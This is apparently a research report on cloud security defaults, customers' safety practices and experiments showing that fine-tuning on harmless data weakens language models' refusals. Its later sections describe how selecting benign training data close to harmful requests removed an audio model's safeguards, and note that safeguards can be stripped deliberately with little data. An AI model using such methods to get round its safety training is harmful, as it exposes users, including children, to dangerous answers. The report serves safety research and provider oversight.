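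Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, scanned the entire IPv4 address range on 3 June 2021 for 18 popular administration tools and checked which copies would let a stranger run commands. Five of the tools manage groups of servers. Three of these, Docker, Hadoop and Nomad, were insecure by default, and between 59% and 74% of their copies visible on the internet were open. For the other two, Kubernetes and Consul, which were secure by default, the figures were 0.1% and 2%.

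These percentages exaggerate the effect of the defaults. People often put a password-protected Kubernetes server on the internet deliberately, whereas a Docker control panel visible from outside is usually a mistake. Even when a good default makes mistakes much rarer, a widely used product can still have many of them. Kubernetes's tiny open share came to 495 servers, nearly as many as Hadoop's 556.

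Snowflake has not published comparable results for its login rule, but larger companies have. Google reported in 2022 that it had automatically turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had halved. Microsoft reported that year that organisations using its security defaults, which include a second factor, had 80% fewer account compromises than its customers as a whole. Both companies were reporting on their own products. Google began with users who already had a backup way to log in, and Microsoft compared different organisations, so part of the gap may exist because those using the defaults were newer or simpler businesses. Even so, halving the number of compromised accounts would be a very large benefit from a change that requires most users to do little more than tap a phone.

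### Old systems and undone defaults

AWS's metadata service is the clearest example of how a new default can leave existing systems unchanged. AWS made IMDSv2, the safer version of the service, the default in a popular edition of its operating system and, from March 2024, let customers make it the default for everything they launched in a region. Neither step changed servers that were already running. In September 2024, 42% of the running servers that Datadog's customers had launched in the previous two weeks accepted only IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

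Over two weeks, 70% of servers used only IMDSv2, but just 32% enforced it. At least 38% therefore left the weaker version open without using it, and could have enforced IMDSv2 without trouble. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reports that about half of servers enforced IMDSv2 by 2025, though older ones lagged behind. The use of blocks on public storage had levelled off.

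A new default gradually reaches most servers as they wear out or customers replace them, but storage buckets can last for decades. A company that created a bucket in 2016 and forgot about it will probably never look up AWS's advice on protecting it.

Customers sometimes undo a safer default. Jupyter Notebook is a program that many data scientists use to write and run code in a web browser. In December 2016, its developers began protecting new copies with a random password. When Karl and colleagues looked in 2021, most of the notebooks open without a password were running versions released shortly after that change, so somebody had removed the password. The researchers found many complaints from users who suddenly couldn't open a notebook they had used for years. One online answer, viewed more than 80,000 times, warned that removing the password was very unsafe and then explained how to do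 it.

Other people can also undo a default before the software reaches the customer. Developers share container images, which are ready-to-run packages of a program and its settings. Morag found 763 public images that set MongoDB to accept connections from any address. Most had few downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. Running such an image exposes a database only if the customer also opens it to the network, but this is a common step, and customers can easily take it without realising that the usual protection is missing.

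Owners rarely fix these mistakes quickly. Karl and colleagues found 4,221 open systems and checked them every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open, 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 3% were secure and still running. Attackers broke into some of the researchers' decoy systems within hours.

### Exposed AI services

AI companies have made the same mistakes. In January 2025, security researchers found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after the researchers reported it. DeepSeek was the provider for people using its chatbot, so this mistake was a provider's, not an inexperienced customer's.

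The best recent data on AI settings concern keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. A key that never expires is useful to thieves, who can resell access to the model or run up large bills. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry creates such keys by default, and that 97% of the organisations using it keep that default. On Amazon's Bedrock, only 17% of organisations use the equivalent keys.

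The first figure counts organisations whose developers have long-lived keys available, and the second counts those that use them. Some Foundry customers may never use their keys, but an unused key still works for anyone who steals it. The 97% figure suggests that customers keep a risky default as readily as a safe one. If the tutor company from the earlier example never changed this setting, someone who found its key in a shared code file could send questions to its tuned model without going through the tutor's website or any age checks there.

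Datadog sells software that detects risky settings, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, but it describes its method and recommends free alternatives, such as temporary credentials tied to a particular program. The general pattern also agrees with academic work. Karl and colleagues set up decoy copies of two Jupyter products, and attackers broke into them 128 times in four weeks. Most of the attacks the researchers examined across all their decoys were attempts to mine cryptocurrency, and AI developers' powerful machines would be especially attractive for that purpose.

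### How much is the customer's fault?

In 2019, the research company Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025. The figure depends on what counts as fault, and people in the industry have often repeated it as if it were a measurement rather than a forecast.

If fault means having the last chance to prevent a breach, the four cases support Gartner. Customers opened the bucket, exposed the database, gave the firewall too many permissions and left accounts protected only by a password. But this definition leaves out whether the provider helped prevent those mistakes or invited them. Snowflake was probably right that nobody had broken into its platform, but it could still have prevented most of the thefts by requiring a second factor earlier.

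Cable and colleagues found large differences in error rates between competing services, which suggests that customers' carelessness was not the main cause. Among private buckets whose permission lists they could read, 5.4% of Amazon's let any stranger change the permissions, which made their private status meaningless. They found no such buckets at Google or Alibaba. The researchers attribute this to Amazon's complicated permission system, since Google offered 14 basic settings and Alibaba just three.

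This comparison is limited because the researchers could read the lists of only about 1% of Amazon's private buckets, and a customer who leaves that list public may well have made other mistakes. Alibaba also did worse in one respect, since 57% of its 123 public buckets with readable lists let strangers write or delete files, compared with 13% of Amazon's. A simple system prevents some errors, but it may force customers to choose a broader permission than they need.

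Providers can also fail at duties that are clearly theirs. AWS's Trusted Advisor tool warns customers about public buckets. Researchers found that it could miss some, and AWS fixed the fault in June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*. A customer that checked its buckets with the tool could therefore have been exposed without being careless. Cable and colleagues put deliberately vulnerable buckets on AWS and saw unsolicited traffic within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to warn them.

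Misconfiguration may also cause a smaller share of cloud incidents than it once did. Datadog reports that Google Cloud estimates 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Fault is hard to assign in these cases too, because the customer may have written the flawed program or failed to update it, or the program's maker may not yet have released a fix.

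### Who should choose the default

Critics of shared responsibility argue that it lets cloud companies blame customers for settings the companies designed. Cable and colleagues say providers need to do more to keep customers' files secure, and urge Amazon to simplify its permissions or provide better tools. Warren and Wyden made a similar complaint about Amazon's metadata service. Their case is stronger because Microsoft and Google both enforce comparable protections by default.

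The usual reply is that only customers know what they need. AWS can't tell whether a public bucket contains a company's logo or patient records, and blocking access to the logo would break a website. Customers also know which old programs depend on the original metadata service. A provider that changed such settings without warning could break websites and programs that customers rely on.

This is a good argument for letting customers opt out, but a weak one for an unsafe default. AWS can decide which mistake is worse without knowing what is in a bucket. An owner whose public bucket is wrongly blocked will notice the broken website and can remove the block in minutes, while an owner whose private bucket is left open may not notice for years. With an opt-out, customers who know they need a public bucket can make it public when they need to, and the many who have no reason to do so don't have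 to do anything.

The argument for leaving choices to customers is stronger when a strict default would disrupt legitimate work. Requiring every hospital database to reject all outside connections, for example, could delay treatment. Snowflake's decision to require multi-factor authentication for human users first was sensible for a similar reason, since an automated program can't approve a login on a phone.

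Governments have begun to encourage safer defaults, but mostly don't require them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asks software companies to sign its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Snowflake signed it in 2024 and presented the end of password-only logins as part of that commitment. The pledge may have helped, but Snowflake also had a strong commercial reason to make the change, because a breach had just affected some of its largest customers.

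### Lessons for fine-tuning

The strongest lesson for fine-tuning services is not to rely on customers to find and turn on a safeguard. Bedrock's filter is optional, much as Amazon's storage block was between 2018 and 2023 for customers who used scripts. The filter may work well, but it helps only customers who know they need it. Someone who has fine-tuned a model on harmless algebra lessons has little reason to suspect that it has become less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

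A default should also apply however the customer reaches the service. AWS protected buckets created on its website five years before it protected those created with scripts, and MongoDB's first safer setting did not cover some installations. Similarly, Microsoft's live filter is inactive when the customer calls a model through a non-standard interface. Release checks avoid this problem if the provider runs them on every tuned model before it can go live, including models that customers trained elsewhere and imported.

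Providers also need a plan for old models. Suppose a service hosts 1,000 tuned models, 100 of which have stopped refusing some harmful requests, and customers replace 50 models a month, starting with the oldest. If those 100 are spread evenly by age, even a perfect check on new releases would leave 70 of them running after six months. Retesting every live model now would find all 100. Fine-tuning services have an advantage over storage services, because a tuned model usually disappears when the provider retires its base model, while a forgotten storage bucket can last indefinitely.

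If the provider immediately took down every model that failed retesting, a school could lose its AI tutor mid-term because the provider had changed a threshold. Snowflake's approach of announcing a deadline and giving customers time to prepare would suit most failures, but a model that readily gave children instructions for self-harm would need faster action.

Jupyter's experience is a warning about safeguards that obstruct legitimate work. If a data scan always rejects violent examples, a customer building a violence classifier may instead train an open-weight model on its own computers, where the provider's other checks don't apply. The provider could allow the training data but restrict the finished classifier to returning category labels, so that it couldn't write violent stories for the public.

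Shared scripts and configurations may matter as much as official settings. Thousands of people copied container images that undid MongoDB's safer default, and developers copy fine-tuning scripts and datasets in the same way. If a popular script turned off the live filter to make testing easier, customers who copied it could go into production without noticing that the filter was off. Providers could reduce this risk by turning the filter back on automatically after a set testing period, such as a week.

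The cloud record is much less helpful in deciding how strict a release check should be. AWS can tell whether a storage bucket is open to the public by reading its settings. A tuned model might refuse 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Welsh, and the provider can only estimate these rates, so it will sometimes reject a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Blocking public access leads to almost no errors of this kind, so its success does not prove that a strict check on refusals would be worthwhile.

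Fine-tuning services are also harder for outsiders to study. Karl and colleagues could search billions of addresses for open systems in under a day, without permission from any cloud company. Nobody can do the same for tuned models, because most are behind a customer's login page. Independent researchers can fine-tune models themselves and measure how the models' refusals change, but only the providers can say how many of their customers' models have changed in the same way.

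## What customers know and do about safety

Providers leave customers to secure their own settings and check whether a tuned model suits its purpose. Surveys suggest that the people who do this work mostly accept the responsibility. But many lack the knowledge or help to carry it out, and some are wrong about what their duties are. There is much less evidence on fine-tuning itself. None of the surveys below measures how many organisations test a model's refusals after tuning it, so the closest available evidence is what people write about the tuned models they publish.

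### Why system operators make mistakes

*Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) is a study of operators, the people who configure and maintain computer systems. The researchers interviewed six operators and then analysed questionnaires from 221 current and former operators. They advertised the questionnaire through blogs, mailing lists and social media in the summer of 2017, so it has no response rate. About 46% of the respondents worked in Germany. The researchers acknowledge that these volunteers probably identify with their work more than the average operator.

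In the questionnaire, 77% of respondents answered yes to "Have you misconfigured something that was relevant for the security of a system?" When given a list of twelve common mistakes, such as weak passwords and delayed updates, 89% admitted to at least one. Almost a third said one of their mistakes had led to a security incident.

Most operators surveyed had seen misconfigurations that they blamed on a lack of knowledge (79%), one person having sole responsibility (77%), a lack of experience (76%) or poor quality assurance (73%). These are percentages of operators who had ever seen each cause, not of the mistakes it produced. One interviewee had misconfigured a hospital's firewall soon after leaving school, exposing many internal systems. Their manager had given them very little training and expected staff to work things out for themselves. Another interviewee said that getting a new system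 to work usually matters more than learning which settings make it secure.

Of the 221 respondents, 211 agreed that they felt responsible for keeping their systems secure, but only 26 agreed that their company budgeted for mistakes. A customer's engineer may therefore sincerely accept a duty to test a fine-tuned model and still have nobody to review the work.

Newer research has similar findings. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) analyses 316 questions about making systems more secure that operators posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Misconfiguration was a major difficulty, especially in controlling access. People post there because they are stuck, so the sample can't show how common such problems are. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, reports that administrators of Kubernetes (the server-management tool from the previous section)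 often overlook bad settings because their development tools don't flag them. Customers of fine-tuning services have a similar problem, because the figures they see during training don't show whether the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether cloud customers know which duties are theirs

The surveys on this point come from companies with something to sell. AWSInsider's *Study Shows Confusion over Cloud Security Responsibilities* (2017) covers a survey by Barracuda Networks, a security company. Oracle and KPMG's *Demystifying the Cloud Shared Responsibility Security Model* (2020) comes from a cloud provider and a consultancy. IT Brew's *More than half of IT professionals aren't familiar with the shared responsibility* (2024) describes a survey that the security company OPSWAT, in partnership with F5, commissioned from the trade publication Dark Reading. Vendors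 rarely publish response rates, so it is hard to know whom these surveys represent.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, 2017 | 550 IT decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Whether they fully understand their cloud security duties | 61% claimed to |
| Barracuda, 2017 | The same | Who secures customer data on rented infrastructure | 64% said the provider |
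| Oracle and KPMG, 2020 | 750 | Familiarity with the term "shared responsibility model" | 55% very familiar, 41% pretty familiar |
| Oracle and KPMG, 2020 | The same | Understanding of the model for all types of cloud service | 8% understood it fully |
| Dark Reading, 2024 | 131 IT and security professionals | Familiarity with the model | 49% familiar |

AWS and Microsoft both make customers responsible for their own data on rented infrastructure, so most of Barracuda's respondents were wrong about who is responsible for it. If both Barracuda figures cover the same people, at least 25% of them claimed to understand their duties fully but made this mistake. Some may have been thinking of the physical disks, which the provider does protect. But 60% also said the provider was responsible for the operating system, and that mistake is harder to explain.

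The surveys that found 96% familiarity in 2020 and 49% in 2024 reached different people, and the later one was small, so the fall does not show a trend. An OPSWAT director told IT Brew that respondents might know the concept without knowing the term. In the 2020 survey, most people who recognised the term did not claim to understand it fully. That gap is more informative because both answers came from the same people. Full understanding was a demanding standard, though, since it covered every type of cloud service, including ones a respondent might never use.

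Respondents to the 2020 survey found finished programs the most confusing type of service, although these leave the customer with the least to do. Hosted fine-tuning may cause the same confusion, because customers could easily assume that the provider also checks everything that matters. According to Oracle and KPMG, nearly half of the respondents had assigned at least one extra person to track how duties differ between providers, which a small company like the school tutor's maker probably could not do.

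Customers' configurations look worse than their answers suggest. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) examines files written in Terraform, a language customers use to describe the cloud systems they want. Files for AWS passed only 15.4% of 4,107 checks on logging and monitoring, and files for Microsoft's cloud passed 16.2%. Some of the files may be examples, and some owners may turn on logging by other means. Even so, these rates are very low for a basic precaution that Bedrock also leaves to its customers.

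### What organisations do about AI models

The surveys of AI users are recent but less specific. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran one that Google commissioned. In it, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern about AI, 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful training examples. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after training on harmless algebra lessons fits none of these categories well, because no data has leaked and nobody has attacked the model.

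Security teams led the work of protecting AI in 53% of organisations. These teams know how to restrict access to a training file, but judging whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager is safe takes different skills. The alliance concluded that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their existing privacy and governance work and miss the newer threats.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers that also sells training, reports the results of a 2026 poll in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 32% thought it could do so within an hour. One in five did not know who would be ultimately responsible for the system. Their organisations may still have a plan, but staff who don't know about it can't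 use it to take a dangerous tutor offline quickly.

Both surveys cover organisations that use AI, most of which have probably never fine-tuned a model. A useful survey would ask customers who have fine-tuned one whether they ran the same harmful requests before and after training, who judged the answers, and what they did about failures. Until someone publishes such results, we won't know what share of these customers test their models or why the others don't.

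*Lost in Refusal* (2026) studies safety after fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages. It advises people to repeat the safety evaluation in every language the model will be used in, including those missing from the training data. They should use the same guard (a program that labels answers as safe or unsafe) to score answers to harmless prompts, because fine-tuning can change how the guard labels a model's answers. A native speaker should also read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

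Suppose the tutor serves pupils in English, Polish and Urdu, and the company chooses 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. Running them on the model before and after tuning produces 6,000 answers. If native speakers check 100 answers per language and spend a minute on each, they need five hours in total. By comparison, tuning a model on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop in the experiments for *Lost in Refusal*. Even a small company could run a test this size. A more likely obstacle is that nobody there knows the test is necessary, or that nobody can read Urdu.

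### What published models reveal

Hugging Face is the largest public website for sharing AI models. People who upload a model usually describe it in a model card, a page about its uses, training and limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million of the site's models to trace how they descend from one another. One family began with a model from IBM and grew to 147 models over five generations.

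A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's, but it still needs new safety results, because the parent's describe the model before tuning.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) looked directly for safety information in the descriptions of 2,688 fine-tuned versions and adapters (small additions such as LoRA's) of four small language models. A keyword filter reduced these to 1,298, and an AI judge then assessed whether each remaining description documented the model's task, training method, dataset and safety. Only 147, or 11%, documented any safety intentions or measures. If none of the discarded descriptions did so, the share of the original group would be about 5.5%.

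The proportion that reported a safety test is probably even lower, since some developers may have mentioned safety without running one. But some developers test without writing it down, and small models like these attract many hobbyists, so the 11% is weak evidence about how often businesses test. It is still good evidence that someone who downloads a tuned model will rarely learn how safe it is.

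These family trees have gaps too. Laufer and colleagues identified a model's parent from a tag on its page, which the uploader or the uploader's software adds. If the tag is missing or wrong, the model is left out of its family tree or placed in another one. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, warn that most models' metadata does not accurately describe their origins. They reconstructed family trees from the models' weights instead.

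A newer method works without tags by testing the model itself. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and a model tuned from it later should inherit some of that increase. If a model tuned on chemistry still assigns unusually high probability to a particular set of algebra lessons, its parent may have trained on them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) suggests that organisations could use this to audit a model they paid an outside company to tune. A school, for example, could check that its contractor had started from the agreed model. A model's origins matter for safety because, as the paper notes, adversarial prompts written against a parent tend to work better on its descendants than prompts written against unrelated models. But a correct family tree doesn't show whether the latest model refuses harmful requests.

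### How licence conditions disappear

A developer of open weights can set safety conditions in a licence, but they protect the public only if they reach whoever ends up using the model. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licences differed in about 48,000 of them (15%). Most of the changes were broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. The licences that most often replaced it, Apache 2.0 and MIT, have no such provisions. Changing the licence label on a model does not necessarily cancel Google's terms, but the next customer may not know they exist.

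Restrictions survive much less often when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces licences from datasets to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. An earlier study of the same kind of chain, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), puts the figure at 0.4%. The reason for the tenfold difference is unclear, but either figure means that these conditions are almost always lost.

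The 15% and the 4.2% are not directly comparable, because the 15% covers every kind of licence, including permissive ones that are easy to comply with, while the 4.2% covers only licences written for AI. Neither figure counts proven breaches of contract. Missing records could also hide conflicts, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out, so the true number of problems may be higher.

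Many developers are probably confused rather than dishonest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that open-source licences were written for software and fit AI poorly. Programmers mostly agree on what it means to modify or merge code, but it is much less clear whether a model's licence should also cover its outputs, or a second model trained on those outputs. Some licences also forbid adding restrictions to derived works, so a developer who fine-tunes a model under such a licence may be unable to add a safety condition.

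*Don't Trust the Label* advises rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or controlled access as well as licences. Hosted services already have contracts and controlled access, but developers of open weights may not know who is using a model derived from theirs three generations later.

### Customers who leave no public trace

The customers who matter most here are businesses that tune models privately on hosted services, and neither surveys nor repositories cover them. If the tutor company used Foundry, it could not upload its tuned model to Hugging Face and would have no reason to publish a model card.

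Even a very broad search of public documents would probably miss customers whose tuned models have failed, because companies seldom publicise them. A customer like Khan Academy is visible because Microsoft wrote about it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents leave out private deals and that their coverage is best around large model developers.

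Surveys probably overstate good practice, since respondents can claim to understand duties they have misread, while model cards probably understate it, because people don't document everything they do. Businesses may test more than hobbyists because they have contracts and reputations to protect, but they might test less if they assume that the provider's release check is enough. The available evidence isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

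### Relying on the customer's word

A provider could ask each customer to confirm that it has tested its model for safety. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers have done so properly, and all 300 confirm it. If another 400 confirm because they mistakenly believe that testing the tutor's algebra was enough, only 43% of the 700 confirmations are correct, and the provider would learn very little from them. Barracuda's results suggest that mistakes of this kind are common.

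More specific questions should help. In the survey by Dietrich and colleagues, 26 more operators admitted to a mistake after seeing a list of examples. A provider could ask how many of 200 harmful requests the tuned model fulfilled in each language. A customer that had tested the model only on algebra would then realize that it could not answer.

Fear of blame may still discourage honest answers. On average, the operators said they had made about four of the listed kinds of mistake and had seen others make more than eight. They could have seen more because they have many colleagues, but the researchers suspect that some were also reluctant to admit their own worst mistakes. More than three-quarters agreed that reviewing incidents without assigning blame helps uncover underlying problems. A provider that suspended every customer who reported a bad result would soon receive fewer reports.

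On a hosted service, the provider can check what a customer says about testing, because the test requests pass through the provider's machines. It could automatically count the standard test requests run on the version the customer was about to deploy. It would need to tell its abuse monitors to expect these requests, since 500 harmful requests in an afternoon look much the same from a careful customer as from a malicious one.

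## Experiments on what ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but the size of the effect varies widely. In studies since 2023, some models barely changed, while others went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering most of them. The effect depends on the kind of training data and on training settings that customers can leave at their defaults. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which outsiders can train and inspect freely, and much less comes from hosted commercial models.

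### The first experiments

Most later studies build on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers imagined a case much like the tutor company's, in which a customer turns a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safeguards and doesn't notice that they have weakened. To find out whether this could happen, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

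The training datasets were typical ones, not chosen for their effect on safety. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images. The researchers trained each model on its dataset for one pass, then sent it 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer against the policy, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

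| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 answers with the top score, up from 18. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system message.

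Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these is among the four categories Microsoft named when it introduced its release check (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm). A check limited to those four could miss the areas where ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage in these experiments. OpenAI's list overlaps more with these areas, since it includes illicit advice and propaganda.

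People can also remove safeguards on purpose, and Qi and colleagues showed that this takes very little data or money.

### How often newer models lose refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much broader test. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained with LoRA, a lightweight method common in commercial services, on 1,600 examples. The researchers sent each version 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge whether it complied. They counted refusals as weakened if the harmful-response rate rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

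Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals far more often than fine-tuning on a single task. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and the coding collection Code-Alpaca) contained general instructions and answers. Among LoRA versions of the seven main models, these weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. The other two datasets each taught a single task, with school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. They weakened refusals in only three of 42 cases, all from training OLMo-2-13B on GSM8K.

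This is fairly reassuring for a company that trains only on worked algebra problems. The tutor company's file is probably riskier, because dialogues with pupils teach the model to respond helpfully to all sorts of messages, much as Alpaca does. Cao and colleagues did not test tutoring dialogues, so this is a guess.

The same data affected some models far more than others. Qwen3-32B fulfilled 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 21.9% afterwards. Ministral-8B started at 24.3%, and one fine-tuned version reached 91.7%.

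Even repeating the same fine-tuning job could change the result. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The highest and lowest of the three rates typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. A customer that retrains on the same file therefore can't rely on the previous version's test results.

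Suppose one in every 10,000 questions that pupils ask an AI tutor is harmful. Over a million questions, a model that fulfils 1% of harmful requests would give one harmful answer, and a model that fulfils 23% would give 23. These numbers are small, but they grow with the number of pupils, and each harmful answer goes to a child.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger safety losses with much less data. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples for five passes, and its harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version of Llama first trained on about 10,000 refusals fulfilled no harmful requests before fine-tuning and 59.6% afterwards. A customer who fine-tunes on a small dataset may therefore undo much of a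 developer's refusal training.

Specialist data can do similar damage. *SafeCOMM* (2025) fine-tuned models on telecommunications material that a customer in that industry might use. Llama-2's rate of harmful responses rose from 5% to 36.7% on one set of harmful requests and from 2% to 20.1% on another. Larger models are not necessarily safer after fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on Dolly left Qwen2.5-32B with a harmfulness score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

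Figures from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count answers differently. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score, while Cao and colleagues counted any compliance. Some researchers count answers that lack a refusal phrase. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most experiments are run only once, with one set of settings, and that different AI judges may disagree about the same answer. Changes measured within one study are more reliable than differences between studies.

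### Typical and selected data in audio models

The most extreme result from fine-tuning on benign data comes from models that take spoken input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open audio models, including Kimi-Audio-7B, on recordings of harmless questions, then tested them with harmful requests read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Kimi-Audio's harmful-response rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

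The researchers had chosen those recordings for their likely effect. They converted the words of every harmless question and every harmful request into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They trained Kimi-Audio only on the quarter of the harmless questions closest to a harmful request. When they trained it on a random quarter of the same dataset instead, the rate was 5.4%, close to the original model's.

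Random data were not always safe, though. Fine-tuning on a random three-quarters of the dataset raised the rate to 32.7%, while using a random half brought it to 2.9%, below its starting level. The results also depended on the test. On a second collection of harmful requests, the rate for the model that had reached 87.1% rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%. The 87% figure is best read as evidence of how bad the loss can get, and the typical customer should expect a much smaller one.

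But a real customer's data are not a random sample either. A chemistry teacher's recordings might be closer to questions about explosives than a French teacher's. Roh and colleagues inspected the selected recordings and could not tell them from the others, so the teacher would be unlikely to notice a problem by listening.

### Why refusals weaken

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

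**Forgetting.** Training on new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested this as one possible cause of weakened safeguards, along with a tension between being helpful and being harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats the problem as forgetting and uses techniques from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. If this explanation is right in its simplest form, a fine-tuned model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

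Cao and colleagues tested that prediction by looking inside the models. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers used the original model to find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Such a formula is called a probe. They then applied the same probe, without adjusting it, to every fine-tuned version. To measure how well it still worked, they calculated

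$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the μ terms are the average scores of the two kinds of request and σ is the typical spread of scores within each kind. Dividing the fine-tuned model's *d′* by the original's shows how much of the separation survived.

At the last word of the request, all 138 versions retained essentially all of the original distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including the one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests.

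The drift in the refusal signal appeared slightly later, at the last formatting token before the model begins its answer. There, the median ratio was 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the rest. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were.

One test request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, it scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B just before the model answered, and the model refused. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca, the score was 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery.

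*DataShield* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuned models still separate harmful from harmless requests but are more inclined to comply. Roh and colleagues saw the same thing in audio models. They assumed that text models instead lose both the ability to recognize harmful requests and the ability to refuse them, but the results from Cao and colleagues contradict this.

The probe worked almost perfectly partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which may differ in style. On requests from other sources, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. A model also may not use the information that a probe finds in it.

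Guo and colleagues tried to establish the cause using the version of Llama that had been trained on about 10,000 refusals. They copied internal states from the model before fine-tuning into the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Replacing the final layer's state just before the answer began restored 97% of the earlier preference for refusing. The result is only limited evidence about the cause, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it is nearly the same as copying the answer's first word.

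Their better evidence is how easily refusals came back. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples had weakened the model's refusals, training on ten examples of refusals brought the harmful-response rate down to zero. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous, so most of that knowledge must have survived. Scores on general benchmarks also stayed broadly stable, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired model had started refusing innocent questions.

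For hosted models, only the provider can use this kind of evidence, because customers cannot see a model's internal states.

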